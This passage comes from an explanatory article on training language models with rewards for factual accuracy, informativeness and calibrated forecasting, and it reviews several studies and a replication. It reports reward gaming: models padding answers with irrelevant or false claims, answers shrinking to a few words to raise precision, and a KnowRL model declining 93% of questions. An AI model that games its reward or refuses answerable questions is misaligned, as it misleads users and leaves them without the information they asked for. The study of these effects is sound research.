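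The penalty for uninformative answers was too small to stop models from giving them. Suppose each claim is independently 95% likely to be true. A bare answer with five claims then scores 0.95⁵ − 0.2 = 0.57 points on average, while a full answer with twenty claims scores 0.95²⁰ = 0.36.

The researchers tried two other remedies. One gave the model an extra point if a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. This barely increased the number of claims. They suspect that the judge kept preferring shorter answers because the longer ones contained so many errors. The other remedy based the reward on the number of claims divided by the number in the original model's answer. Answers got longer, but accuracy fell to the lowest level of any version they tried on all three tests, as one might expect when a false claim raises the count as much as a true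 one. They conclude that developers have to choose between short, accurate answers and detailed ones with more errors.

Models also learned caution faster than facts. On TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, MiMo-7B's rate of wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy rose mainly afterwards. The caution could also depend on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question had no answer. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test, the model's score on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

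### Paying for the facts a question needs

Other experiments reward answers for covering a list of facts prepared in advance, so importance counts toward the reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, made the lists from what the model already knew. They had an untrained model answer each question eight times, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and kept the true and important ones, without duplicates. The reward combined an answer's coverage of the list, its accuracy on the listed facts, and a small model's estimate of how truthful all its claims were. It also included minor rewards for quality, length and format.

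For Qwen2.5-14B, the balance between the list and the truthfulness estimate made a large difference:

| Reward | Precision, biographies | Recall, LongWiki | Comparisons won, LongFact | Comparisons won, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 46.8% | 66.1% | | |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 36.9% | 36.8% | 15.3% |
| List only | 48.8% | 67.8% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Half list, half truthfulness | 61.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% | 65.5% |

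Training with the truthfulness reward alone produced accurate answers that left out a great deal, and the judge rated them poorly. Combining that reward with the list kept more than half of the gain in precision without losing recall. The very high win rates are less impressive than they look, because the answers were compared with those of a base model that had not been trained as a chat assistant.

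Li and colleagues also tested a reward for precision plus the number of claims, and their result conflicts with Chen and colleagues' finding about detail. On LongFact, adding the claim count raised the share of comparisons won from 29.6% to 70.3%, and precision fell by only about two points. This experiment started from a different version of the model, which had learned from another model's answers and gave much less detail than the untrained one. It may have had plenty of relevant facts to add before it needed padding. A reward for the number of claims therefore isn't always harmful, but it keeps rewarding additional claims no matter how many the model has already made.

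Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, returned to the problem of brevity that some of them had met in 2025. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote a list of key points for each question, and another model merged the two lists. Some points were required and others optional. An answer's coverage score is

0.8 × share of required points covered

until it covers all the required points. Only then do optional points add anything, up to another 0.2. With five required and four optional points, an answer that misses one required point but includes every optional one scores 0.64. An answer with the five required points and nothing else scores 0.8, so extra detail can't make up for a missing essential.

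They trained Qwen3-4B with five different rewards. "Full support" in the table is the all-or-nothing reward for an answer without unsupported claims:

| Reward | Answers with full support | Key points covered | Claims per answer | Creative-writing comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Full support | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Full support, number of true sentences, judge's preference | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
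| Full support, key points | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 18.0% |
| Full support, key points, judge's preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Key points | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |

When trained on key points alone, the model covered more of them but made more mistakes, because the coverage score doesn't check the rest of the answer. Wang and colleagues favor the reward in the fifth row, which weights full support at 0.5, key points at 0.4 and the judge's preference at 0.1. The model trained with this reward beat the original in every column, but it lost most of the gain in fully supported answers. They found much the same trade-off with a second small model.

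The third row adapts Chen and colleagues' reward, and the researchers conclude that such general rewards for detail and relevance do little to improve coverage. The evidence for this is weak. The adaptation replaced precision with the all-or-nothing reward, so it didn't test Chen and colleagues' actual reward. The original model's coverage score also looks doubtful. On biographies written from memory, it covered 39% of the key points, while every trained version covered about 4%, including the one trained only to cover key points. Something other than the reward probably differed between those tests. Without the biographies, the third row's reward raised coverage from 48% to 55% instead of lowering it. The reward for full support alone still reduced coverage, to 43%.

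### Rewarding specific answers and useful reasoning

For short questions, developers can reward specificity directly. In *InFact*, the source of the Barack Obama birthplace example, Cohen and colleagues trained models on 3,000 questions with correct answers at several levels of informativeness. A correct answer earns 1/√j, where j is its level and level 1 is the most informative. "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1. Before using this reward, they taught the models to replace each correct answer with one from the next level up, and each wrong answer with "I don't know".

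Llama-3.1-8B's informativeness score on GRANOLA QA, the test with answers from fine to coarse, rose from 53.4 to 64.2. Ordinary training on the most informative answers had reached 58.0, so the reward added something beyond the new data. On TriviaQA, the trained model gave fewer wrong answers but also slightly fewer right ones:

| Out of 100 TriviaQA questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 53.5 | 47.2 |
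| Wrong | 46.5 | 20.1 |
| Declined | 0 | 32.7 |

The model gave about six fewer right answers and 26 fewer wrong ones, which is an improvement if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the credit for a right one.

This reward can still favor vague answers. Take the model that assigns a 75% probability to somebody having been born in Honolulu, 82% to Hawaii and 97% to the United States. Its expected rewards are 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 for naming the city, 0.82/√2 − 0.18 = 0.40 for the state and 0.97/√3 − 0.03 = 0.53 for the country. Naming the country has the highest expected reward because an error lowers the reward more than vagueness does.

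For two thirds of the training questions, the levels measured how complete an answer was rather than how specific. These questions had several correct answers, such as a list of awards, and the top level was the complete list. The models therefore learned about completeness as well as specificity. In a sample of 200 errors, 13% were answers much longer than the original model's. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to treat longer answers as more informative.

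None of these experiments paid for true claims by their surprisal. The closest is *RLP* (2025), which rewards a model for reasoning that helps it predict the next piece of an existing text. The reward is

log P(next piece given the text and the reasoning) − log P(next piece given the text)

If reasoning raises the probability of the piece of text that actually follows from 10% to 40%, the reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If that piece was already 99% likely, even perfect reasoning earns only 0.014 bits. This reward is the log score relative to q, where q comes from a version of the model that doesn't reason first. The average reward equals the average improvement in the log score, so it is positive only if the reasoning helps. This avoids the padding problem because the text, not the model, determines what there is to predict. For the same reason, a model can't learn from this reward which facts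 are worth telling a reader.

### Repeating the experiments

Published gains from such training may not be reliable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods, including Chen and colleagues', and couldn't fully reproduce any. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the results on the same tests. No method substantially improved the original model.

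Their run with Chen and colleagues' reward raised precision from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general questions. The number of true claims fell slightly on both. But the run had about a tenth of the original training and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. It shows that the reward doesn't work quickly, but the published result could still be right.

Amatya and colleagues found that biographies with more true but irrelevant claims earned higher rewards, even when the reward included the relevance judge. The model hadn't yet exploited this much. Such claims appeared in 36% of its biographies, no more than with the other methods that produced long answers.

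Another method, KnowRL, shows how far a score can drift from what people want. It gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model with belief p expects 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 from answering, so it should decline unless p is above 2/3. This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring with a confidence target of 2/3 and an extra point for everyone, which sounds reasonable. Yet on 500 hard factual questions, the trained model's published version behaved like this:

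| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Right answers | 9 | 2 |
| Accuracy on the questions it answered | 2.0% | 5.7% |

KnowRL's developers reported the last row as an improvement in accuracy. The model became much safer, with wrong answers falling from about 440 to 33, but it didn't become better informed.

A model trained with a method called FAITH had the highest precision on biographies in the common test, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the original model. The method would have looked good to anyone who checked only precision, but the average length of the biographies had fallen from 274 words to 3. In this case, the drop came mainly from the examples used to train the model before the reward was introduced, which were short answers to quiz questions.

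Differences of a few points between rewards mean little, because the choice of source or judge can change the results by much more. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web searches, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. Removing irrelevant claims also lowered precision, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions. These drops are probably overstated, because human checkers agreed with only 55% of the removals. In the key-point study, the original model's coverage on one set of biographies was 82% according to one automatic judge and 36% according to another.

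Amatya and colleagues trained with each method only once. Their comparison also didn't include a reward for surprisal or for the specificity of short answers, so there is still no direct comparison of all the views on a single model. Most of the models in these experiments had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Leading models can recall far more facts, so they may pad their answers less, but they may also be better at finding weaknesses in a reward.

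### Training forecasters on proper scores

Rewards are easier to design when the model can't choose the question and has to state a probability. For questions with known answers, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a proper scoring rule for the model's stated confidence to the usual reward for being right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) defines the total reward as 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the score for the stated confidence. If that score is the Brier score, a model that assigns probability p to its answer and reports p has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving its most probable answer, but overstating its confidence lowers its expected reward.

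*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five proper scores as rewards for forecasting. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026, and tested it on 965 others. Each question came with summaries of articles published before the forecast date. Three of the scores were the Brier score, the log score and the *spherical score*, which divides the probability given to what happened by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast probability of "yes". The other two came from the *beta family*, which lets the developer choose at which probabilities errors matter most. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 50%.

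The test events happened 28.5% of the time, so always forecasting 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.285 × 0.715 = 0.204. Skill in the table is relative to this score. *Calibration error* is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, and lower is better.

| Training reward | Brier score | Skill against the base rate | Log score (nats) | Calibration error |
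|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 9% | −0.559 | 0.110 |
| Brier | **0.1648** | 19% | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 19% | **−0.513** | **0.043** |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 18% | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 18% | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 15% | −0.554 | 0.095 |

Training with four of the five rewards roughly doubled the model's skill. Using the base rate of the training questions (27.0%) as the reference gives almost the same results, so the skill doesn't depend on knowing the test outcomes in advance.

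A large part of the improvement came from correcting forecasts that were wrong on average. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the improvement into less *bias*, meaning forecasts that are too high or too low overall, less random *noise*, and more *information* about which events would happen. The figures are percentages of the original model's Brier score:

| Training reward | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
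|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

After training, the models gave low probabilities much more often. They had apparently learned, among other things, that most events in such questions don't happen. A user could have made some of this correction by lowering the original model's forecasts. A simple correction like this couldn't add information, and gains in information made up only about an eighth of the log-trained model's total improvement, but more than a third of the Brier-trained model's.

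The narrow win for Brier training on its own score was probably luck. When the researchers repeated Brier and log training from three random starting points each, log training had the better average Brier score (0.1651 versus 0.1662) and again had the lower average calibration error (0.043 versus 0.066). The Brier-trained models again had more information, but also more bias and noise. Averaging forecasts removes noise, so a developer who plans to average many of them might prefer Brier training, while someone who will act on a single forecast might prefer log training. The other three rewards had only one run each, and all five used the same training settings, which may have suited some rewards better than others.

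Rewarding the model for how much its score beat the market's instead would have made no difference here. The model wrote eight forecasts for each question, and the training method subtracted their average reward from each forecast's reward. The market's score would have been the same for all eight, so the subtraction would have removed it. Turtel and colleagues left out a step in some versions of the method that also divides by the spread of the rewards, to preserve the incentive for honest forecasts.

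A market price would still have been a useful comparison in the test. The model read summaries of current news, which traders could also read, and the study compares it only with other versions of itself. The model's skill of 19% against the base rate therefore doesn't show how much information, if any, its forecasts add to the market price.
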